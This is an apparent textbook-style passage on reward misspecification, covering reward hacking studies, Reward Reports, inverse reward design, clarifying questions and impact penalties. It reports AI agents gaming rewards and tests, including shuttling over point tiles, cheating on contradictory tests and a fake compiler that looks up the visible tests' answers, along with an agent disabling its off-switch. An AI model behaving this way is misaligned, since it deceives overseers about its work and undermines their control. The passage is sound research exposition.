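The ontological cases don't all have the same cause. Using speed in place of commute time looks like a design mistake, because anyone who knew both measures could have worked out that a parked car may raise the average speed of the others. Ignoring political cost counts as missing information only if no one had told the designer that it mattered. The glucose case is a failure only for a patient who would put cost before risk. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk by giving more insulin, but at $0.32 a unit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each.

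### Whether stronger agents exploit omissions more

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models grew, unless designers took countermeasures. Research from 2025 and 2026 on language models has found more mixed results.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid worlds into text. Each world has an observed score, which the model receives, and a hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed score. In a world called Boat Race, arrow tiles give points and the hidden goal is to complete laps. After training, the two largest models stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile, which earned them about 22 observed points and a hidden score near 0. Before training, the models did badly and showed no such gap between the two scores.

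In a second world, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present, although the designer never wants it to take the shortcut. The smaller models got hidden scores near 0. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached a hidden score of about 10 and an observed score of about 25, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 25 and 40. The 14-billion-parameter runs in both worlds stopped before training had fully converged. Larger models got better hidden scores in this world but not in the first, and the gap between hidden and observed scores remained in both.

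These failures also differ from the stopped car on the ramp. Completing laps in Boat Race would have earned about 50 observed points, more than twice what the models earned by shuttling. The models found a nearby source of points and never tried the better policy, so a more thorough search would have both raised the score and better met the designer's goal. In the world with the supervisor, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the move to the shortcut.

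Other evidence suggests that stronger models exploit omissions less. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with a written specification and visible tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as the specification required. Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, but even the strongest had one. The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

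Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the visible tests. But a weak model can also fail the hidden tests because it lacks the skill to make the features work together.

Two other papers suggest the opposite. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tests that contradicted the written instructions. More capable models generally cheated more to pass them, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in the environment it studied, reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain size, along with a measurable ability to reason about what the grader would accept.

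A likely reason for the disagreement is that a stronger agent is better at finding loopholes, but a stronger language model is also better at guessing what the designer left unsaid. Pan and colleagues' agents could not make such guesses, because they knew nothing about traffic or epidemics beyond what they learned from their simulators and rewards. Çağatan and Zhao saw this ability when they tested large models in Boat Race without further training. A reasoning model completed laps without being told the goal and scored 48 on the hidden measure. A model of the same size without extended reasoning scored −9, and only 22 after the researchers told it to complete laps.

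Models are still unreliable at guessing what they haven't been told. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with unstated requirements, such as respect for someone's privacy, and the best model passed 48.3% of them. *FDE-Gym* (2026) describes a test in which agents deliver a working system and can question the people involved. No model scored above 0.82 even with every rule supplied, and withholding the constraints lowered the scores of the three leading models by an average of 0.28. Withholding more information lowered their scores by only another 0.04, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, perhaps because a model that has begun to look for constraints also finds out what the client needs. A weaker model, GPT-5.5, fell from 0.51 to 0.15 and then to about 0.05. Both tests concern instructions given to finished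 models rather than rewards used in training, but they suggest that designers can't yet rely on the model to supply missing facts.

### Writing down what the reward leaves out

Sometimes people already know the missing information, as the physicists knew how not to use the tokamak's coils, and documentation can make it explicit. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard document that a design team starts before deployment and keeps revising afterwards. Its six sections cover basic details of the system, the intent behind the reward, the people and institutions it affects, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance.

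Several entries correspond closely to the gaps described above. Designers list the measures that make up the reward and say where they came from. They then list "oversight metrics", measures that matter but are not in the reward, and explain why they left them out. In the highway example, average commute time would have been an oversight metric, and anyone watching it would have seen it rise when the car stopped merging. In other entries, designers explain how they chose the relative weights, under what conditions the measurements are valid, and what reward hacking others have already seen in similar systems.

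The section on institutions deals with disagreement. Designers list the stakeholders and their role in later versions of the report, along with any affected parties whose interests the designers have decided not to consider. They also record how users can contest the system's decisions. The earlier white paper adds trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups as outside readers. The form doesn't require anyone to consult these people, but readers can see when an entry has been left blank.

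The maintenance section sets a regular date for revisiting the report and lists events that should prompt an earlier review, such as an oversight metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand for an audit from a stakeholder group with the power to make one. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* later used Reward Reports as an example of documentation that continues after deployment.

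There is little evidence on how well this works. Gilbert and colleagues give completed examples, including one for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, but they don't test whether teams that write such reports catch more errors. They put together the BlenderBot report with help from the chatbot's designers, using material Meta published when it released the chatbot, so the report couldn't have exposed a gap before the release. Filling in a form can also help people recall what they know, but they will still leave out situations that nobody has imagined.

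Theory gives some support for reopening the report. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an incomplete reward can keep improving outcomes if the designer regularly revises it to name the quantities that are currently worth the most relative to the resources they use. In the content example, those are revenue and engagement quality at the start, when both are scarce. Once all four quantities reach 5, none is worth more than another, and a designer who stops the system there keeps the true value at 20. The guarantee holds only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer revises the reward. The designer must also know the current level of all four quantities, including community well-being, which was originally left out because it was too hard to measure.

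## Inferring the intended reward from the written one

Reward Reports rely on people to notice what a reward leaves out, while inverse reward design gives part of that work to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this method in 2017. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environments the designer had in mind. It works out which other rewards would have led to equally good behaviour in those environments, then avoids plans that some of them would score badly.

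### The lava example

In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to drive overland to a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. When the robot comes to lava, the perception system has no category for it. Its output is meaningless and the reward computed from it is arbitrary, so the robot may drive straight into the lava.

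Alice had tried the robot only on ground without lava, where a reward with a large lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. Her choice of reward is therefore no evidence of what she wants the robot to do about lava. It is evidence of what she wants it to do about grass, because a different weight on grass could have changed the route. An agent that has both the reward and Alice's map can draw these conclusions.

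Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The agent similarly interprets the written reward by considering what other rewards the designer could have written.

### The likelihood and the posterior

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if it leads to a high true return in the training environment. Let p be the written proxy, w a candidate for the true reward and M the training environment. G(p, w) is the return, as scored by w, of an agent that follows p in M. The probability of the designer writing p if w is the true reward is then

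P(p | w, M) = exp(β × G(p, w)) / Z(w)

The number β (beta) sets how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

P(w | p, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × G(p, w)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the agent sees the proxy, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the probability afterwards. Z(w) is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(β × G(q, w)) over every proxy q the designer could have written. Z(w) has to stay in the formula because it varies with w. Without it, a candidate that gives high returns to all behaviour would look well supported whatever the designer wrote.

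Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires the agent to solve a planning problem to find what it would do under q, and there are infinitely many terms when the weights in a reward can take any value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One computes the sum over a random sample of proxies. The other borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The agent plans in the training environment using the written reward, treats the resulting behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations.

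### What the delivery robot would infer

Suppose the delivery robot initially assigns a probability of one half to each of two possible penalties for a broken vase, 0 and 8. Its designer wrote 0 in the reward function.

If no vase was present in training, the robot would have taken the short route and earned a reward of 6 whichever penalty the designer wrote. The designer's choice therefore gives no evidence about vases, so the posterior stays at one half. When there is a vase on the short route, that route is worth either 6 or −2, an average of 2, while the long route is worth 4. The robot therefore takes the long route and doesn't break the vase.

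Now suppose a vase did stand on the short route in training, and the designer had to write either 0 or 8. The robot takes the short route if the designer writes 0 and the long one if the designer writes 8.

| True cost of the vase | True return if the designer writes 0 | True return if the designer writes 8 | Chance of writing 0 at β = 1 | Chance of writing 0 at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.550 |
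| 8 | −2 | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.354 |

At β = 1, the posterior probability that breaking the vase carries a penalty of 8 is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.881), or about 0.003. The short route then has an expected reward of nearly 6, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. At β = 0.1, the posterior is about 0.39 and the short route's expected reward is only 2.9, so the robot takes the long route.

The switch comes at a posterior of one quarter, or a β of about 0.23. At that β, a designer who knew the vase was worth 8 points would still write 0 about one time in five. The method therefore protects against situations the designer never saw, but it protects against the designer's mistakes only to the extent that β allows for them. But if the designer wrote 0 because the vase really was worthless, a robot with a β as low as 0.1 wastes 2 points on every delivery.

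The formula depends on the behaviour a proxy produces, not on the numbers in it. A designer who wrote a penalty of 1, thinking that would be enough, would get the same short route as one who wrote 0, and the robot would draw the same conclusion from both. A human reading the penalty of 1 would notice that the designer cared about vases. On the other hand, if the designer typed +8 by mistake and training contained no vases, the mistake would not affect behaviour there, so the robot would disregard it.

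### Planning for the worst candidate

Averaging over the candidates was enough to save the vase because a one-half chance of losing 8 is a large risk, but averaging adds no extra caution about rare disasters. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves that maximising the expected return under an uncertain reward is the same as planning with the average reward. In the example of the phone call to the owner, planning with the average reward led the robot to risk a vase that had a one-in-ten chance of being valuable.

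Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning. The agent samples reward functions from the posterior, scores each plan by its lowest total reward under any of them, and picks the plan with the highest score. If the sample includes a penalty of 8, the short route scores −2 and the long route 4, however improbable that penalty is.

The agent can look for the worst reward once for a whole plan or separately at each step. In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. The researchers suspected that this was because the step-by-step version can use a different sampled reward to penalise each kind of terrain, whereas the whole-plan version needs a single reward that penalises every dangerous kind.

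Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every plan's score under just one candidate reward doesn't affect which plan has the best average, but it can change which has the best worst case. If the designer describes the terrain so that one plan scores zero under every candidate, the agent will choose that plan unless another scores above zero under all of them. Of three reference points, the average behaviour from training worked best, because the agent then defaults to behaving much as it did in training.

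### Experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often their robot entered lava and compared it with a robot that took the written reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that detected lava, but the designer had had no reason to give it a weight. A second version modelled reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test, one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava if that reward relied on the wrong sensor. Rewards based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the robot that inferred the intended reward went to a target that both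 sensors classified as one.

The other two versions had no lava detector. The robot observed each square as 50 numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and target, and attached rewards to its output.

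The inferring robot reliably avoided lava in the versions with ready-made features and did about as well with the raw numbers. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier labelled each square before the reward function scored it, and had a fair chance of labelling some lava as target. These results show that the inference can work when nobody has thought of lava, but the designers were simulated and the maps were small enough for the robot to compute exact plans.

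### What the agent must already have

The method shifts some of the designer's burden, because the agent needs a model of the training environment as the designer pictured it. For the delivery robot, that is the floor plan without vases. If an engineer supplied an accurate map of the building instead, the robot would treat the designer's 0 as a deliberate judgement about vases and, at β = 1, break one.

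The same holds for the designer who rewarded pressing the wrong switch. An agent that interprets that reward using the designer's mistaken wiring diagram can infer that the designer wants the safe state, and then press the other switch. If it uses the real wiring instead, it will infer that the designer wants the unsafe state.

Designers can more easily keep a record of what they considered if the system helps create it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that proposes the next test environment, choosing the one where the designer's response would reveal the most about the true reward. The designer then revises the reward to work there too. He and Dragan tested this on a simplified driving task with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. Rewards designed this way led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the track, than rewards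 designed on random or obviously difficult environments. Some of the proposed environments exposed near misses that broke none of the researchers' seven rules. However, the program can only propose environments from an existing collection, and He and Dragan say it works best when that collection covers everything the car will meet.

The agent also needs features whose values change when it encounters something new. If lava and dirt produce identical readings, the agent cannot tell them apart. Even when the readings differ, at least one of the candidate rewards must be close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot received terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent the true reward well.

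In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) simulated a designer whose true reward depended on products of features. When the program's candidate rewards included only weighted sums of features, which were too simple to match the true reward, its uncertainty shrank, but it still chose badly in new environments. A wider set of candidates solved this, even though the designer still answered questions about simple rewards. When the designer adds features later, He and Dragan's program can reinterpret all the earlier proxies.

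The inference also depends on which proxies the designer could have written. In the second delivery example, the robot assumed that the designer had considered writing 8. If the designer forgot that a vase penalty was possible, they had only one option, and the posterior should have stayed at one half. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) warn in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that an agent can infer a worse reward if it gets these unstated options wrong. The LessWrong post *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* distinguishes the case where, as here, the best option is in the robot's version of the set but not in the human's.

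Finally, someone has to supply the prior. In the lava example and the delivery robot's first case, the training environment adds no information to the prior, so the agent's caution comes entirely from it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that a prior the designer gives an agent is a component of the algorithm like any other, so evaluators should judge it too. If a vase was valuable and the designer gave that a prior probability of 0.1 instead of one half, the designer would have replaced a misspecified reward with a misspecified prior.

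### How fallible a designer to assume

β is hard to choose because it describes a person's behavior. Mindermann and colleagues found that it may need tuning for each application, since a low value wastes information and a high one can make the agent read too much into the designer's choices. In their tests, they used 0.5 both to simulate the designer and to interpret the simulated designer's answers, so the agent had the right value from the start.

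Research suggests that rewards inferred from people's behaviour can be badly wrong if the model of the person is wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming the β-style model of choice impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a simulated person who looked only a few steps ahead missed a better reward further away, and the program inferred that the person didn't want it. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that tiny, specially constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of people would help.

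Fitting β to the individual is one such improvement. In simulations for *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the fitted values were highly accurate. A default β that was too low led to behaviour about as good as a fitted one, which is some reason to assume a less reliable designer when unsure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers random errors but not systematic ones. No value of β fits a designer who errs consistently in one direction. If a designer sets penalties too low in every environment, the agent would take the repetition as evidence that the low penalties are intended.

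Another option is to make the designer's job easier, so there are fewer mistakes to allow for. Designers usually need one reward that works in every training environment, and a change that corrects the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment and combined the rewards by multiplying their likelihoods. They tested this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to keep away from a person and a vase. On average, participants took 51.4% less time than when writing a single joint reward, and the combined reward lost 69.8% less true return in new environments.

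The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With all five present, every environment was about as hard as the whole problem. The researchers also showed participants the desired path and asked for a reward that would produce it. This removed any uncertainty about the goal and tested whether people could turn it into numbers.

### When caution stops the robot

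Worst-case planning can make an agent useless. Suppose unfamiliar objects stand on both of the delivery robot's routes, each with a possible cost of 0 or 8. The worst case is −2 for the short route and −4 for the long one, while standing still is worth 0, so the robot delivers nothing. If it treated the two costs as equally likely and averaged over them, it would take the short route, which has an expected value of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot avoids good unfamiliar things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as dangerous ones, such as lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be necessary.

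*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* addresses the same problem without modelling the designer. It assumes only that the true and written rewards have a correlation r on the states that a trusted reference policy visits. The agent then maximises its return under the worst reward consistent with that assumption. In states the reference policy never visits, that reward can be arbitrarily bad, so the agent avoids them as it would lava. Elsewhere, the calculation reduces to maximising the written reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy's usual behaviour. The penalty shrinks as r approaches 1.

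To keep the agent from becoming too cautious, a second version considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In five test environments, including highway traffic, epidemic control and language-model training, the general method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that also penalised departures from a reference policy, and it stayed competitive on the true reward. But the second version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features left out of training. This restriction reduces needless caution only if the designer has listed the right features. r is also as hard to choose as β. The best setting ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing, and there is no principled way to choose it yet.

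### Several sources and no single true reward

A written reward is only one kind of evidence about what people want. Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off as choices that people are more likely to make the better they serve the true reward. For example, a person who switches a robot off prefers that it stop rather than do whatever it was about to do. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the true reward, the agent can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods, as Ratner and colleagues did for separate proxies.

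Multiplying the probabilities from two sources goes wrong when the sources conflict because one of their models is mistaken. Suppose the penalty for breaking a vase might be 0, 3 or 8. The designer's written reward gives these values probabilities of 99%, 1% and 0%, and the owner's past behaviour gives them 0%, 1% and 99%. Starting from equal priors, multiplying leaves the robot certain that the penalty is 3, even though each source gave that value a probability of only 1%.

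Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, wanted the agent to become less certain in such cases. Their algorithm simulates some runs by an agent following the first reward and others by an agent following the second, then finds a reward that would explain all the runs together. Repeating this with different proportions of the two gives a range of rewards. They proved that following any of these rewards gives at least as much true return as following the worse of the two originals.

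A simulated kitchen with one supply of flour illustrates a trade-off. One reward function gives a high reward for cake, the other gives a high reward for toast, and both give a small reward for pasta. The agent can make dough, which is a step towards cake or toast but rules out pasta. The algorithm makes dough, because neither original reward would lead to pasta. A variant that allows for an error in each number separately leaves the flour unused, because both high rewards might be errors. Which choice is right depends on how the original rewards are wrong, which the agent doesn't know.

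All these methods are easiest to justify if there is one true reward to find. But the building's owner and tenants value a broken vase at 8 and 1 respectively, and neither figure is a noisy reading of the other. The theorem about the two switches showed that even a single designer may have no reward that is right in both the designer's model and the real environment. In response, He and Dragan say that they assumed a unique true reward only to run their simulations, and that their study with experts did without one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues deliberately leave open which reward is the true one. Both responses work reasonably well for uncertainty about one person's wishes, but they don't settle a disagreement between people.

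Researchers have since applied parts of the idea to language models. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) treats a learned reward as a noisy estimate of the true one, and defines the risk of a training update as the probability that the new policy is no better than the old one under the true reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested whether a language-model agent could discover a hidden safety objective by reflecting on its experience in five small grid worlds and five text scenarios. The agent found safe behaviour within 5 to 15 episodes when it received one extra bit at each step indicating whether its action was unsafe. Agents that reflected on the reward alone became less safe and used their reflections to justify exploiting it.

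## Asking people and limiting irreversible effects

Inverse reward design can leave an agent with several candidate rewards and no way to choose between them. If the delivery robot plans for the worst one, it may stand still. The robot could instead ask someone about the vase. Or it could avoid doing anything that people couldn't fix later, so that a wrong guess does less harm.

### Asking only where plans conflict

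Mechergui and Sreedharan turned their Expectation Alignment framework into a procedure for choosing which questions to ask. The procedure covers a simple kind of expectation, in which the designer wants the agent to reach some states and never enter others. It also assumes that the designer correctly predicts which policies are optimal in their own model of the task, so any error comes from wrong beliefs about the environment.

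The agent starts with the designer's model and the reward as written. If some optimal policy visits a state in that model, the designer can't have meant to forbid that state, because they would have foreseen the visit and rejected the reward. The forbidden states must therefore be among those that no optimal policy visits. Similarly, the states the designer wants the agent to reach must be among those that every optimal policy visits. These two sets include all the forbidden and desired states, but usually include other states too.

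The agent can't read these lists directly from the reward values, because people often reward intermediate steps to steer an agent and ignore states that they consider impossible or certain. To test a state for the first list, the agent adds a bonus for visiting it and looks for a policy that still earns the best possible return on the written reward. If even that policy never visits the state, no optimal policy does. For the second list, the agent looks for a policy that earns the best return without visiting the state, and adds the state if none exists. Each search is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

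The agent then uses its own model of the environment to look for a policy that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. If it finds one, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it finds the policy that departs least from the two lists and asks, only for the states where that policy departs from them, whether it needs to avoid or visit the state. A yes becomes a fixed constraint, and a no removes the state from its list. The agent repeats this until it finds a policy that requires no more questions, runs out of states to ask about, or discovers that no policy can satisfy the answers.

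Suppose the delivery robot's state records whether a vase is broken. The designer's floor plan shows no vases, so no policy breaks one there, and every state with a broken vase goes on the first list even though the designer never thought about vases. In the real building, the short route leads to such a state, so the robot asks about it. Once the designer confirms that it must not break the vase, the robot can only take the long route. It would also have to ask about the squares on that route, because no optimal policy on the floor plan uses them, even though nobody minds if the robot goes there.

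Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the procedure on five grid-world domains, each in four sizes, with grids from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12. In each domain the simulated designer had a false belief, for example about where the obstacles were or which doors the robot could use. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 in a small four-room layout to 14.25 on an 11 × 11 grid with a moving walkway unknown to the designer. A modified version of inverse reward design, which asks the designer no questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. Minimax-regret querying, another method, solved no problems within its 30-minute limit because it had to compute a set of policies that grows exponentially. The new procedure averaged under four minutes even on the largest grid.

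The test was easier than real use would be. The answers came from the correct lists, so the simulated designer never misunderstood a question. The procedure was also given the designer's mistaken model, whereas in practice somebody would have to find out what the designer believes. The baseline skipped the inference step of inverse reward design and instead gave every state on one list a positive reward and every state on the other a negative one. The comparison is therefore better evidence for asking about conflicts than against the original inverse reward design.

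### Agents that guess instead of asking

Language-model agents usually have no explicit model of what the user believes, so they have to notice when something is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice on 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its actions), for 20,160 runs in total.

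Nobody answered the agents' questions during these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result under complete instructions.

| Missing from the instructions | Completed the task | Completed it within the constraints | Estimate with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
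| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that doesn't know its goal soon gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. An agent that doesn't know the constraints can finish the job without noticing that anything is wrong, like the delivery robot that breaks the vase. The tasks were designed to include tools that gave access to protected information, which helps explain why no run succeeded without the constraints. But the agents rarely asked about constraints, so answering their questions would have helped little.

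*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. When the instruction named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the description was vaguest and fitted several objects, that figure was 8.6%. The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but the possible damage hardly affected how often they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared systems and couldn't be undone.

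The model and the harness both affected how often agents asked the user questions. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in up to 44.5%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its developer's harness but 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that the developer's harness presented asking the user as an explicit option. If so, designers may be able to get agents to ask more often without retraining the model.

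### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asks about everything also causes problems. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, and a person who approves nearly everything may stop reading the requests. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *LHAW* that questions interrupt the user, delay the work and, when there are too many, erode the user's trust.

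Researchers removed details from existing tasks to create 285 underspecified variants, then let agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. On 100 variants that required various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% when it couldn't ask questions and on 78% when it could. With the original instructions, it succeeded on 100%. Being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 32 percentage points, about the same as Opus's 31, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs and Opus in 73%.

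Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. When the prompt described a user ready to answer, the model asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points. It achieved about two-thirds of the gain with fewer than half as many questions, which suggests that it had some sense of which ones mattered.

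Calling the vase's owner was worthwhile only if the improvement in the decision outweighed the trouble of the call. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a related principle to a language model agent, which asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its actions. Prompting may not be enough to produce this judgement. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

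One proposal is to train a model with two rewards, one for asking when a query is ambiguous and answering when it isn't, and one for asking questions whose answers make the correct response more likely. The training examples need labels showing which queries are ambiguous, so someone must already know where information is missing. A model trained this way might still overlook a kind of ambiguity that nobody labelled.

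### Penalising changes to what the agent can do

Sometimes nobody is available to answer the agent's questions, or nobody has realised that there is something to ask. For such cases, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a cautious approach called attainable utility preservation. The agent pursues the written reward but is penalised for actions that change its ability to pursue other goals.

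The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards to represent these other goals. The agent isn't paid these rewards. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, it learns Qᵢ(s, a), the Q-learning estimate of what it could earn if it pursued Rᵢ instead. It compares this with Qᵢ(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

New reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

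R is the written reward, and λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. Dividing by the scale expresses the change as a share of what the agent could otherwise achieve, so the size of the auxiliary numbers doesn't matter.

Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary rewards at random, assigning each state a number between 0 and 1. Random rewards carry no information about what the designer wants, but they can still help because different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An action that puts many states permanently out of reach therefore tends to lower the attainable return for many rewards, probably including the correct one. Five random rewards were enough to discourage the side effect, whereas the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number if the values of different goals were unrelated.

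In the delivery robot example, suppose there are two auxiliary rewards that happen to favour different states, one with the vase intact and the other with it broken.

| Auxiliary reward favours | Best return after doing nothing | Best return after breaking the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact vase | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| broken vase | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The changes differ so much because the robot can't mend a broken vase but can always break an intact one later. The penalty is 12 and the scale is 20, so breaking the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.6λ. If the written reward ignores vases, the short route is now worth 6 − 0.6λ and the long route 4, leaving aside penalties for ordinary moves. The robot takes the long route once λ exceeds about 3.3, even though the designer never mentioned vases.

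The same penalty protects the vase much less if the designer typed +8 for breaking it. The short route is then worth 14 − 0.6λ, so λ would have to exceed about 16.7 to save the vase.

### Tests in small and larger environments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. A standard Q-learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An agent with the penalty avoided all three and passed two tests of whether the penalty itself caused strange behaviour. This agent could plan nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the environment.

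In one of these, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. When the penalty compared the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so putting it back avoided further penalties. The formula removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

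An impact penalty can also remove a robot's incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. If the penalty counts such delayed effects, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door to save the vase doesn't reduce that penalty.

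In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and they separately measured how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network generated by compressing the agent's view into one number.

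On an easy building task, the penalty cut side effects to 27.8% of the level produced by the same algorithm without it. On a harder one, where new cells appeared at random, side effects fell to 39% and reward rose to 111% of the levels without the penalty. With more green patterns to avoid, side effects fell only to 63% and the agent earned less reward. On a removal task, side effects fell by only a quarter. Using more than two auxiliary rewards worked poorly, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also note that the agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning.

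### What the penalty misses

The penalty depends on what the agent can do, which is only indirectly related to what people care about. If the delivery robot's motor wakes a sleeping tenant, the robot can still do everything it could do before, so the harm adds nothing to the penalty. Effects far from the agent may go unpenalized for the same reason. The penalty also doesn't depend on a vase's value, so with the same λ and auxiliary rewards, the robot would go equally far out of its way to avoid breaking a worthless vase or an heirloom.

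The penalty also works poorly for tasks that require large changes. A robot that demolishes a building must make many states permanently unreachable. Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem with a simpler penalty on the total mass of waste from a chemical plant. The controller might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. The plant shuts down if the penalty weight λ is high, and it may release toxic waste if λ is low.

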